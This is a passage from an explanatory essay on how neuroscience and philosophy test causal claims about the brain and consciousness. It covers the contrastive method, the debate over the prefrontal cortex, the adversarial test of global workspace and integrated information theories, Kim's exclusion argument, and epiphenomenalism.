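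There are good reasons to doubt that a processor is a fair stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more robust, and that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. They argue that many of the differences should make the processor easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor, behaves predictably and allows any experiment. That is true of those differences, but not of specialisation, because a processor is designed to run any program. Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same chip and differ in their programs. If brain areas are more specialised for particular tasks, removing one should be more informative than removing a transistor.

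The outcome was also very crude, because whether a game starts depends on many operations at once. Physiologists try to design tasks that isolate one. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors could have been more useful if the processor had repeated a single calculation, but they reply that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that requires only one brain function.

A single transistor may also be the wrong size of part to remove. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She is right that the card is necessary for the display, though she doesn't know how it works. Jonas and Kording agree that removing a whole graphics chip might reveal this kind of division of labour, but they don't count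 that as understanding.

Fakhar and Hilgetag argued from the processor experiment that parts should be removed in combination. This would reveal transistors that can replace or counteract one another, but there are more than six million pairs alone to test. Even exact Shapley values would only measure how much each transistor contributes to starting Donkey Kong, without showing that some of the transistors perform addition.

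### How stable, how specific, and at what level?

The philosopher James Woodward, a leading defender of the interventionist account of causation, has proposed questions about causes whose answers can be matters of degree. In a 2010 article on causation in biology, he asked how stable a causal relation is, how specific it is, and which level of description is best for stating it.

A relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Z makes a difference to the behaviour in three of the four possible states of X and Y, while X makes a difference in only one of the four states of Y and Z. Z's influence is therefore more stable than X's, though neither is completely stable. The influence of LIP on monkeys' choices was real but unstable, since it faded within a few hundred trials. Asking about stability makes such a result informative, because researchers then have to find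 out which conditions matter instead of arguing over whether LIP is "really" necessary.

Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. Woodward compares the switch on a radio with its tuning dial. Both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects the programme. Z might be like the switch. If the firing rate in X set the direction of the fish's escape, X would be like the dial, even though its Shapley value is a quarter of Z's. Z's role would then be permissive and X's instructive. The stimulation experiments suggest that MT's role is also instructive.

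A causal claim is at a suitable level if it includes the details that make a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. In the processor, a claim about an adder would explain more than a claim about any one of its transistors. If both escape pathways were active in the fish, "X was active" is too detailed an explanation of its escape, because it would have escaped through Y anyway. "At least one of the two pathways was active" is better, because the fish would not have escaped if neither had been active.

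## Do experiments on consciousness isolate experience from its causes and effects?

A person watching for very faint flashes will see some and miss others, even when the flashes are identical. An experimenter who compares brain activity on the two kinds of trial has kept the stimulus constant and let the experience vary. Researchers call this the contrastive method, and Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of consciousness*, credits the psychologist Bernard Baars with setting it out explicitly. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* expresses it as a subtraction:

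NCC = C − U,

where C is the activity when the person is conscious of the stimulus and U is the activity when the person is not.

Faint stimuli are one way to do this. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside the human skull, also lists binocular rivalry and backward masking. Logothetis produced binocular rivalry in monkeys by showing each eye a different picture. In backward masking, a second image follows the first so closely that people often miss the first. Lengthening the gap between the two images makes the first easier to see, but it also changes the stimulus. Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, therefore recommend comparing trials with the same visual input but different perceptions.

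The method relies on people to sort the trials into "seen" and "unseen". Suppose flashes look clear, faint, very faint or like nothing at all, equally often. A cautious person who says "seen" only for the clear ones will label the other three kinds "unseen", although two-thirds of those trials involved some experience. A bolder person will say "unseen" only when they experienced nothing. Activity on the first person's "unseen" trials could therefore be mistaken for unconscious processing when it accompanied a faint experience. *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* defends simulations and EEG evidence that such differences distort the results. The dispute is hard to settle because no outside measurement can confirm that someone experienced nothing.

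### What the subtraction leaves in

Even perfect sorting would not isolate experience. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* recounts how, in 2012, Jaan Aru and colleagues and Tom de Graaf and colleagues independently divided the neural correlates of consciousness into three parts. The prerequisites come before an experience and make it possible, the substrate underlies the experience itself, and the consequences follow from it. For example, attention to the right part of the screen could be a prerequisite of seeing a flash, while remembering the flash, deciding what to say about it and pressing a button are consequences.

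Suppose, for illustration, that a person is attentive on half the trials, and sees a flash on 70% of those trials but on only 30% of the rest. Then 70% of the seen flashes, and 30% of the missed ones, come from attentive trials. Suppose also that the person remembers 90% of the seen flashes and none of the missed ones. Areas involved in attention and memory will then be more active on "seen" trials, as will whatever underlies the experience, so all three will show up when seen and missed trials are compared. The memory areas might easily show the largest difference.

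This seems to have happened with the P3b, a broad positive wave in the EEG that peaks more than 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. In masking experiments, the wave and the share of digits that people saw increased in much the same way as the gap between digit and mask lengthened, and some researchers proposed the P3b as a signature of consciousness. Michael Pitts and his colleagues tested this in three phases. People first did a distracting task while shapes appeared in the background, and many didn't notice them. The researchers then asked about the shapes, which alerted people to them, and had them repeat the task. In the last phase, people had to judge the shapes. An earlier negative wave appeared in both phases in which people were aware of the shapes, but the P3b appeared only in the last phase, when the shapes mattered to the task.

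Stanislas Dehaene, who developed one of the leading theories of consciousness, had championed the P3b. In his Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026), he accepted that it is not always present when people become conscious of something. He thought it unlikely that the distracting task had merely delayed the P3b. In later experiments of this kind, people asked about the second phase reported seeing the stimuli on 50% to 100% of trials, so some trials that researchers count as conscious may not have been.

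### Experiments without reports

Experimenters can also exclude the consequences of experience by not asking people what they see and inferring it from reflexive eye movements instead. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with it and then jump back. If one eye is shown stripes moving left and the other is shown stripes moving right, the drift mostly follows the direction the person currently perceives. In *Perceptual Rivalry*, eight people watched stripes that moved at 6.7 degrees per second, and their eyes drifted in the perceived direction at about 1.1 degrees per second on average.

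*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes an fMRI study by Frässle and colleagues (2014) that used this reflex. In one condition people reported each switch in what they saw, and in the other they only watched while the researchers inferred the switches from their eyes. In both conditions, the researchers subtracted the activity during a replay, in which the picture on the screen really did change, from the activity during rivalry. Rivalry produced extra activity in frontal areas when people reported the switches, but nearly all of it disappeared when they only watched. The researchers concluded that the frontal activity reflects reporting and introspection, and does not drive the switches.

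This is good evidence that frontal activity doesn't cause the switches, but weaker evidence that frontal areas play no part in seeing. People also consciously saw a change during the replay, so subtracting the replay removes any activity that accompanies every conscious change. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, warned that attempts to exclude the consequences of experience can also exclude relevant evidence. Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to what a person sees. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* notes that if one eye is shown horizontal motion and the other vertical motion, the eyes drift diagonally, although the person sees only one of the two motions.

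Recordings from single neurons gave a different result from fMRI. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, showed monkeys upward motion in one eye and downward motion in the other, and inferred from their eye movements which direction they saw. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobe, switched on and off with the perceived direction, even though the monkeys did not report what they saw. An fMRI voxel containing neurons preferring each direction might not have shown the change.

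But even without a button to press, a monkey or a person may notice each switch, remember it or wonder when the next will come, so prefrontal activity could still be a consequence of seeing. An experiment that Dehaene describes tried to leave no time for this by showing monkeys a new picture every 100 milliseconds. A classifier could still identify the pictures from the activity of prefrontal neurons. At that speed, elaborate thought about each picture is an unlikely explanation, but it is also less certain that the monkeys consciously saw each one. Researchers face this trade-off in every such experiment, because the things they remove to isolate experience, such as reports and time to reflect, are also their best evidence that it occurred.

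### Does seeing depend on the prefrontal cortex?

Silencing or damaging the prefrontal cortex should help show whether its activity is merely a consequence of seeing, since seeing would then remain intact. According to Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. Giulio Tononi's rival integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself as an integrated whole. Its supporters think the network responsible lies mainly towards the back of the cortex, and predict that people would still see faces if an experimenter inactivated only the prefrontal cortex.

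Lesion studies have not settled whether consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex. Melanie Boly, Tononi and their colleagues argued in 2017 that people can remain conscious after losing large parts of it, even on both sides. But Dehaene and his colleagues found a subtler deficit in 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, who needed a longer gap between a digit and its mask to see the digit. Even when they named digits as accurately as healthy people did, they were less likely to say that they had seen them. *A little history goes a long way* describes monkeys that behaved as if blind after researchers removed frontal and parietal cortex on one side of the brain and disconnected the visual cortex from those areas on the other. Their visual cortex was intact, but because the operation affected both frontal and parietal areas, it cannot show that the frontal areas were the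 essential ones.

Defenders of a prefrontal role can reply that most lesions leave some prefrontal tissue, which may be enough, and that a damaged brain has months to reorganise. This reply is reasonable, since monkeys overcame the silencing of LIP within a few hundred trials. It would be stronger if defenders said how much tissue is enough, because otherwise their theory is compatible with almost any conscious patient. Their opponents need a similar defence against the 15 patients. They can say that the damage impaired attention, which is a prerequisite for experience, or that it affected a consequence of experience by making people less willing to say "seen".

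The evidence from stimulation is also divided. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* cites a study of electrical brain stimulation in 67 people with epilepsy. Stimulation often produced an experience or a movement in sensory and motor areas, but did so far less often in association areas, including much of the prefrontal cortex. If prefrontal activity were part of seeing, one might expect stimulating it to produce visual experiences. But prefrontal neurons that respond to different things are mixed together, unlike those in MT, and a current that excites them all at once may not resemble the pattern for anything in particular.

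In anaesthetised rats, stimulating the prefrontal cortex with a drug that mimics the transmitter acetylcholine restored wakeful behaviour, while stimulating the parietal cortex did not. Similarly, *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports that animals woke more slowly when the prefrontal cortex was inactivated, but not when the parietal cortex was. These results concern whether an animal is awake, and an area could control that without contributing to what the animal sees once it is awake.

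The most informative test would suddenly silence the prefrontal cortex on both sides in people who could say what happened. Researchers may soon be able to come closer to this. In *Where Does Conscious Experience Come From?*, Scott reports on a plan to use focused ultrasound, which can alter activity several centimetres inside a healthy person's brain without surgery.

### A test that both sides agreed to

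*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared the two theories directly. Supporters of each theory and a larger group of neutral researchers, who called themselves the Cogitate Consortium, wrote down in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

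The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so half of the pictures belonged to categories that did not matter to the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields neurons produce. The other 34 had epilepsy and already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

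| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both places, but orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at some sites at the back, and a prefrontal burst only when the picture appeared |
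| Which areas synchronise? | Higher visual areas with V1 and V2, throughout | Higher visual areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither pattern on the measure agreed in advance |

Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, classifiers told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. They could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity, although people presumably saw the direction as well as the face. The failure to decode direction from prefrontal activity is a problem for a theory on which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of. But failing to decode information does not show that it is absent, and Dehaene attributes the failure to recordings too coarse to pick up the relevant neurons. That could happen, since fMRI of the macaque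 face areas missed information about identity that single neurons carried.

The missing burst at the end of a picture is harder for supporters of the workspace theory to explain. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, so the equipment could detect a burst. None showed the predicted pair of bursts, and a less restricted search found only one electrode with a similar pattern. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, since the theory links experience to how the parts of a network affect one another. This failure is less clear, because only 12 of the electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of the theory also suggested they might have predicted synchrony at the wrong frequency.

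Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown, but only 25 of 657 electrodes there showed this. Dehaene objects that this success means little, because visual neurons respond to a picture even in an anaesthetised animal, so his own theory predicts the same activity. If he is right, the Bayes factor for this result is close to 1. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, similarly object to the whole experiment because several other theories share the predictions about the front or the back of the cortex. A failed prediction can therefore count against several theories at once without showing which of the remaining ones is right.

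The experiment also did not use the contrastive method. Every picture was easy to see, and a separate memory test suggested that people saw even the ones that did not matter to the task. Ferrante and his co-authors say they aimed to challenge the two theories rather than to find the neural correlates of consciousness. Using only visible pictures is a sensible way to test whether a proposed mechanism is necessary, since a mechanism that is missing during a clear experience can't be necessary for it. But without unseen pictures, the experiment can't show which of the observed activity was related to experience and which would have occurred anyway.

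### Were people conscious of the pictures the whole time?

Both the predictions and the judgment that they failed depend on the assumption that people experienced each picture for as long as it was on the screen. Dehaene denies this, arguing that people may have registered a picture for a moment and then thought about other things, without noticing when it vanished. The original prediction, as he quotes it, was that there would be a burst at the end only if people consciously detected the ending.

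This explanation can be tested, although it looks like an excuse made after the fact. People who do two tasks in quick succession are slower at the second, apparently because some central stage of processing handles one thing at a time. Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni (2026) used this effect by asking people to make a decision about a sound just after a picture appeared or vanished. The picture's appearance slowed the decision, even when the picture required no response, but its disappearance had very little effect. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* notes that earlier experiments had not measured when people gain access to what is in front of them, which made the brief prefrontal activity hard to interpret.

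The result supports Dehaene's account of when a picture occupies the central stage. It shows when people experienced the picture only if experience requires that stage, which is the point in dispute. Someone who locates experience in the visual cortex can accept that the picture interferes with other tasks only briefly and still hold that the person sees it for the full second and a half. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If people are often not conscious of the thing in front of them, an experimenter cannot infer how long an experience lasts from how long the stimulus is shown.

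The consortium's second experiment did compare seen and unseen pictures. People played a difficult video game while faces and objects appeared in the background. Occasionally, half a second after a picture appeared, the game asked whether they had seen it, so researchers could record half a second of brain activity before the players knew they would have to report. In early results Dehaene showed in February 2026, an EEG wave associated with awareness began after about 200 milliseconds, and the P3b appeared only after the question. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from many more neurons.

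The collaboration did not end the hostility between the camps. The New York Times (2025) reported that the study became caught up in the sort of conflict its organisers had hoped to avoid. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

### Looking for what makes a difference

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, think the search for neural correlates relies on a doubtful assumption, that experience consists of separate elements whose correlates researchers can find one by one and add up. They compare this view of experience to Lite-Brite, a toy in which a child makes a picture by pushing coloured pegs into a lit board. But seeing a face may change how everything around it looks, and an experience of a whole scene may not divide into parts that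 could each occur alone.

They propose looking for difference-makers of consciousness instead. A difference-maker is a variable that would systematically change experience if an experimenter set it to different values. This approach applies the interventionist account of causation to experience, and it has several advantages over looking for a minimal sufficient system. A difference-maker does not have to be necessary or sufficient for experience, so compensation and redundancy cause less trouble. It can also affect experience by degrees. For example, the left prefrontal cortex made a difference to how easily Dehaene's 15 patients saw a digit, whether or not anyone can see without it.

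The proposal does not by itself separate an experience from its prerequisites. The retina greatly affects what people see, but few people think visual experience occurs in the eye. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* develops the proposal with an idea from the philosopher Carl Craver, who holds that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Applying this idea to Aru's and de Graaf's division gives two tests.

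| Kind of activity | Does changing it change the experience? | Does it change when the experience changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Substrate | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence | No | Yes |

Binocular rivalry can serve as the second test. When perception switches between the two pictures, the light on the retina stays the same, so the eye seems to be a prerequisite. The activity of most of the relevant cells in the inferior temporal cortex changes with the perceived picture, and stimulating face-selective sites there can change how a face looks, so that area appears to pass both tests.

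An experimenter can't change an experience directly. Something else has to change first, such as attention or activity in the visual cortex, and that may affect the area being studied by a route that does not involve the experience. Also, if the substrate of the experience sends signals back to an earlier area, that area will change with the experience and pass both tests even though it is only a prerequisite. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* concludes that combining stimulation with inhibition might identify some of the activity that constitutes an experience, but not all of it.

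### Causing an experience or constituting it

Neural activity might cause an experience, as a match causes a fire, or it might constitute the experience, as the motion of the molecules in a gas constitutes its heat. The motion does not cause the heat as a separate event, because the heat is the motion, described in another way. This difference matters for how to interpret an intervention.

Whether the neural activity causes the experience or constitutes it, silencing the activity would abolish the experience and stimulating it would bring the experience back. Timing does little to distinguish the two possibilities. A cause normally comes before its effect, whereas heat does not lag behind the motion that constitutes it, but reports of when an experience began are much too imprecise to reveal a lag of a few milliseconds.

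In principle, blocking a later step could show whether neural activity causes an experience or constitutes it. If activity in the visual cortex causes experience by way of the prefrontal cortex, then silencing the prefrontal cortex should abolish the experience while the visual activity continues, but if the visual activity constitutes the experience, the experience should remain. However, a person whose prefrontal cortex had been silenced might be unable to notice, remember or report an experience that remained. In that case, "I saw nothing" would be the expected answer on both accounts. A normal description of a picture shown during the silencing would be much better evidence, because it would show that a person can see something and report it without the silenced area.

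## Could conscious experience have no effects?

Whether neural activity causes an experience or constitutes it, we can still ask whether the experience affects what a person does. Suppose a woman touches a nettle, feels a sting and pulls her hand away. The neural activity behind the sting might account for the whole movement, even though it seems obvious that the sting made her do it.

Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but that mental events have no effects on anything physical, so experience never contributes to behaviour. Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, distinguishes a strict version, on which mental events have no effects at all, from a milder one, on which they may affect other mental events but nothing physical. On either version, a sting and the movement that follows it have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm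 do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century doctors used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it.

### Huxley's whistle and Jackson's qualia

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing its machinery. He thought the same was true of people. In his view, the feeling of willing an action is only a sign of the brain state that causes the action.

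Huxley's evidence was behaviour that seemed to go on without consciousness. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain sits still and appears blind. Yet if someone slowly tilts the hand it is sitting on, it climbs to the edge and balances there, and if something irritates its skin, it jumps around a book in its way. Huxley also described a French sergeant with a head wound who spent a day or so in an altered state every few weeks. In that state he did not react to pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water, but he could still dress, smoke and write a letter. When his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, the sergeant carried on writing on the next. The last page was blank except for his signature, but he then added corrections to it where the words would have been.

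Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. His argument has a more serious weakness, which is that consciousness may contribute to an action even if the action can also occur without it. Monkeys can judge motion when the brain area LIP is inactive, although LIP influences their choices when it is active. Huxley's frog also did much less than an intact frog, and would starve because it did not feed itself.

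Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, defended a narrower claim about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurtfulness of pain or the smell of a rose. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that physical science leaves this fact out. He then argued that qualia could be real and still have no effect on the physical world, though he allowed that they might affect other mental states. Robinson goes further in *Précis of William S. Robinson's Epiphenomenal Mind* and denies that sensations, beliefs or pleasures contribute to behaviour, giving different reasons for each.

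Jackson did not think the apparent effects of pain counted against his view. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and then the image of John Wayne's head moves the same way. The film and the projector produce both images, even though the first looks like the cause of the second.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The example of the film suggests only that experience could be idle. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that mental properties must be idle unless they are themselves physical. It has several versions, one of which runs as follows:

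1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, unless the event is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes that would each have been enough.
4. Behaviour is not systematically overdetermined.
5. Therefore mental properties do not, as a rule, cause behaviour.

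The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes one defence of the first premise. Scientists have successfully explained many physical events without ever having to include a separate mental event among the causes. This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody has traced all the causes of a complex human action. The fourth premise allows for occasional overdetermination. For example, several of Julius Caesar's wounds may each have been enough to kill him. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every wince had two independent sufficient causes.

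Kim's main target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion, while the other rival positions each reject a different premise. Interactionist dualists, who think a non-physical mind acts on the brain, reject the first. People who reduce the mental to the physical reject the second, and compatibilists reject the third.

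The argument may prove too much, because the same reasoning would suggest that being a hurricane never causes damage. Hurricanes also depend on physical particles that can be arranged in many ways. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is faulty. Others reply that we still need to explain how a higher-level property can have effects when its physical basis is already sufficient for them.

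### Is pain identical to neural activity?

Identity theorists reject the second premise. If a pain is a pattern of neural activity, as heat is the motion of molecules, then the pain has all the effects of that activity and is not a separate cause.

The usual objection to identity theory is that different kinds of nervous system can produce the same mental state. If an octopus can feel pain, then pain cannot be identical to a pattern found only in human brains. An identity theorist can answer that human pain is one pattern and octopus pain another. But then "pain" names several similar properties, and a person and an octopus in pain need not share any of them.

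Another objection to identity theory is that nobody can explain why a particular pattern of neural activity should hurt. This gap in our understanding does not show that pain and the activity are distinct. Identity theory gives the simplest answer to Kim's argument, but a perfect correlation between pain and neural activity would not show that they are identical, because epiphenomenalists expect the same correlation.

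### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply challenges the third premise. *Proportionality* (2021) illustrates the reply with his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but she would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo therefore thought that the target's redness, not its being scarlet, caused the peck. A cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should include what made the difference and leave out the rest.

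Yablo thought a mental state is related to its neural basis as red is to scarlet. If slightly different neural activity would have produced the same pain and the same wince, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the exact neural activity is.

Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test. A property makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in the most similar situations where the property is present, and does not occur in the most similar situations where the property is absent. Suppose a woman's brain could be in any of three states as a taxi approaches. It is actually in state A, and B is the state it would most easily have been in otherwise.

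| Brain state | Does she intend to hail the taxi? | Does she raise her arm? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No |

Her intention passes the test, but state A fails it, because without state A she would have been in state B and would still have raised her arm. In this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the opposite of what we would expect from Kim's argument. But if she would have shouted in state B instead of raising her arm, her intention would fail and state A would pass. Which of them passes therefore depends on how her brain works, and experiments could help to establish that.

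Both accounts have critics. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger (2021) identifies two problems with their account and offers a replacement closer to Yablo's. In *Disproportional mental causation*, Tiehen (2011) argues that a mental state can be a cause without being proportional to its effect. For example, a man might shout because of a stabbing pain in his left foot, even though a similar pain in his right foot would also have made him shout. The pain's location is irrelevant to the shout, but it would be odd to deny that the pain in his left foot caused it.

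These replies work better for intentions than for felt qualities. Philosophers can define an intention largely by what it leads people to do. Anyone who understands colours and knows that a target is scarlet can also work out that it is red, but nobody can work out how an experience feels from a description of neural activity. If the hurtfulness of pain is a further property, as Jackson thought, the comparison with red and scarlet gives no reason to think that it has effects.

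### Can anyone intervene on an experience alone?

When a dentist gives an anaesthetic, the patient stops feeling pain and stops wincing. On the interventionist account of causation, this seems to show that pain causes wincing. James Woodward and others have used this account to defend mental causation.

In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner restates an objection he presented in 2010. An intervention on pain must affect the wince only through the pain. But if pain depends entirely on neural activity, nobody can change the pain without changing that activity, which can affect the wince directly. Philosophers call such a manipulation "fat-handed" because it acts on the effect by more than one route. On the original definition of an intervention, therefore, no intervention on pain is possible, so pain cannot count as a cause.

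Woodward responded by revising the definition so that an intervention on a mental property may also change its physical basis. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober gave a reason for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) illustrates with mice. To find out whether long tails in parents cause long tails in their offspring, a biologist can cut off the parents' tails and leave their genes alone. The offspring still grow long tails, so the parents' tails were not the cause. This test makes sense because tails and genes can vary separately. But if pain depends on neural activity in the way non-reductive physicalists believe, no one can remove the pain and keep the activity, so the lack of such a test is no evidence that pain has no effects.

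Shapiro and Sober are right about that, but their point only removes an objection to mental causation and is not evidence for it. In *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018), Baumgartner argues that, under non-reductive physicalism, no data could favour a model in which the mental has effects over one in which it has none. Woodward thinks the two models describe the same causal structure, so there is no causal difference to test for. Baumgartner objects that this would make the long dispute between non-reductive physicalists and epiphenomenalists meaningless.

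Alexander Gebharter has used causal graphs to argue for exclusion, and Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, defend the interventionist view against him. A simple argument from graphs is that once we know the neural activity, also knowing about the pain doesn't help us predict the wince, which would normally count against a direct causal link between them. But once we know the exact shade of Sophie's target, also knowing that it is red doesn't help us predict her peck, and it would be strange to conclude that redness is irrelevant.

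### Why experiments cannot decide

Let N be the neural basis of an experience, E the experience and B some behaviour. Each is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A simple model in which the experience has an effect is

E = N, B = E.

In the epiphenomenalist's model, the neural activity produces the behaviour directly:

E = N, B = N.

| What the experimenter does | If the experience has an effect | If the experience is idle |
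|---|---|---|
| Only records | N, E and B occur together | N, E and B occur together |
| Silences N | No experience, no behaviour | No experience, no behaviour |
| Stimulates N | Experience and behaviour | Experience and behaviour |
| Removes E while N continues | No behaviour | Behaviour |

The two models differ only in the last row, and nobody can carry out the experiment in that row. When two recorded brain signals have a hidden common cause, an experimenter can force one of them on and see whether the other changes. Experimenters can't do this with an experience, because the only known way to change it is to change the brain.

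The models would also differ if, by chance, N occurred without E on some trials. But an experimenter learns about people's experiences from what they say or do. If experience has no effects, their words depend on neural activity and not on E, so they would report an experience on those trials too, and the experimenter could not identify them.

*Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (2025) likewise concludes that epiphenomenalism fits the evidence equally well. *Pushing brains* claims more broadly that neuroscience can show only that mental events and brain events occur together. That seems too sceptical, because stimulating the face-selective area of a patient's brain changed what he saw. This is good evidence that activity there either affects experience or helps to constitute it. It is harder to tell whether the experience then affects the brain.

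Experiments could in principle support one rival view, that a non-physical mind acts on the brain and the first premise of Kim's argument is false. If so, some neurons should fire when their physical causes are insufficient. Physiologists have not found any, but they have also never recorded everything that influences a neuron while a person makes a decision.

Finding that a brain signal has no effect on behavior would not show that experience has no effects. Even if LIP had no influence on how monkeys judge motion, their experience of the moving dots might depend on other neurons that did influence those judgments. If researchers silenced the neural basis of an experience and an action continued, they would have shown only that the action can occur without the experience. People who touch a hot stove, for example, can pull their hand away before they feel pain, but the pain might still make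 them hold the hand under cold water. Similarly, Libet's experiment leaves open whether the urge to move caused people's reports of that urge.

### Could anyone know about an idle experience?

If experience has no effects, a woman who says "I am in terrible pain" does not say it because she is in pain. The neural activity that causes the pain also causes her words, and it seems she would say the same even if she felt nothing. Her statement then appears worthless as evidence, as does anything an epiphenomenalist says about experience. This is the self-stultification objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism.

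Robinson, who wrote that entry, replies that we can know about something even if it doesn't cause our knowledge. Suppose that pain causes the brain activity that leads to a report of pain. Nothing in the later activity shows how it came about. That activity conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not have occurred unless the pain had just occurred. But this is equally true if the pain and the report have a common cause, so the epiphenomenalist can claim the same knowledge. A barometer likewise provides information about a storm, even though the storm does not move its needle.

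This reply shows how a report could be accurate, but it is less clear how anyone could know that it was. We trust barometers because people have noticed storms following falling needles, and they noticed the storms because the storms affected them. An experience without effects has never affected anyone's brain, so no one could have checked reports against it in this way.

A similar difficulty led Jackson to change his mind. In 1982 he had compared pain and behaviour to two newspapers' reports of the same football match. One report is good evidence that the other exists, although neither caused the other. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson points out that we know newspaper reports have common causes only because of how newspapers affect us. Our knowledge of what it is like to see red must also have a causal source, and he argues that this source is purely physical. He adds a rough rule that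 our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He therefore concludes that Mary does not learn about anything non-physical when she leaves her room. In a later essay he writes that he has "capitulated" to physicalism.

Chalmers offers epiphenomenalists a different defence. He thinks we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so an experience is part of the belief we form about it and need not cause that belief. This might justify a belief about a present pain, but it helps less with memories of past pains. Michael Pauen argues that an epiphenomenalist needs such memories as evidence that certain brain events regularly produce pain, but that a pain with no effects could not leave a trace in memory. Alexander Staudacher compares Pauen's challenge to the demand that we prove we are not brains in vats, and thinks epiphenomenalists may reasonably ignore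 it.

That comparison seems too generous. Everyone faces the possibility of being a brain in a vat, but people who think that pain is neural activity, or that it affects neural activity, can at least explain how pain leaves a memory. De Brigard (2014), in *Self-Stultification Objection*, argues that Robinson bears the burden of proof, while Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, defends him.

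### Would evolution produce an idle experience?

One objection to the view that conscious experience has no effects is that experience evolved, and natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how well organisms survive and reproduce. Jackson replied that a trait can evolve as a by-product of a useful one. A polar bear's thick coat is heavy, which slows the bear down, but natural selection favoured the coat because it is warm. Similarly, experience could be a by-product of useful brain processes. This is a good answer to the simple version of the objection, because evolution produces many by-products.

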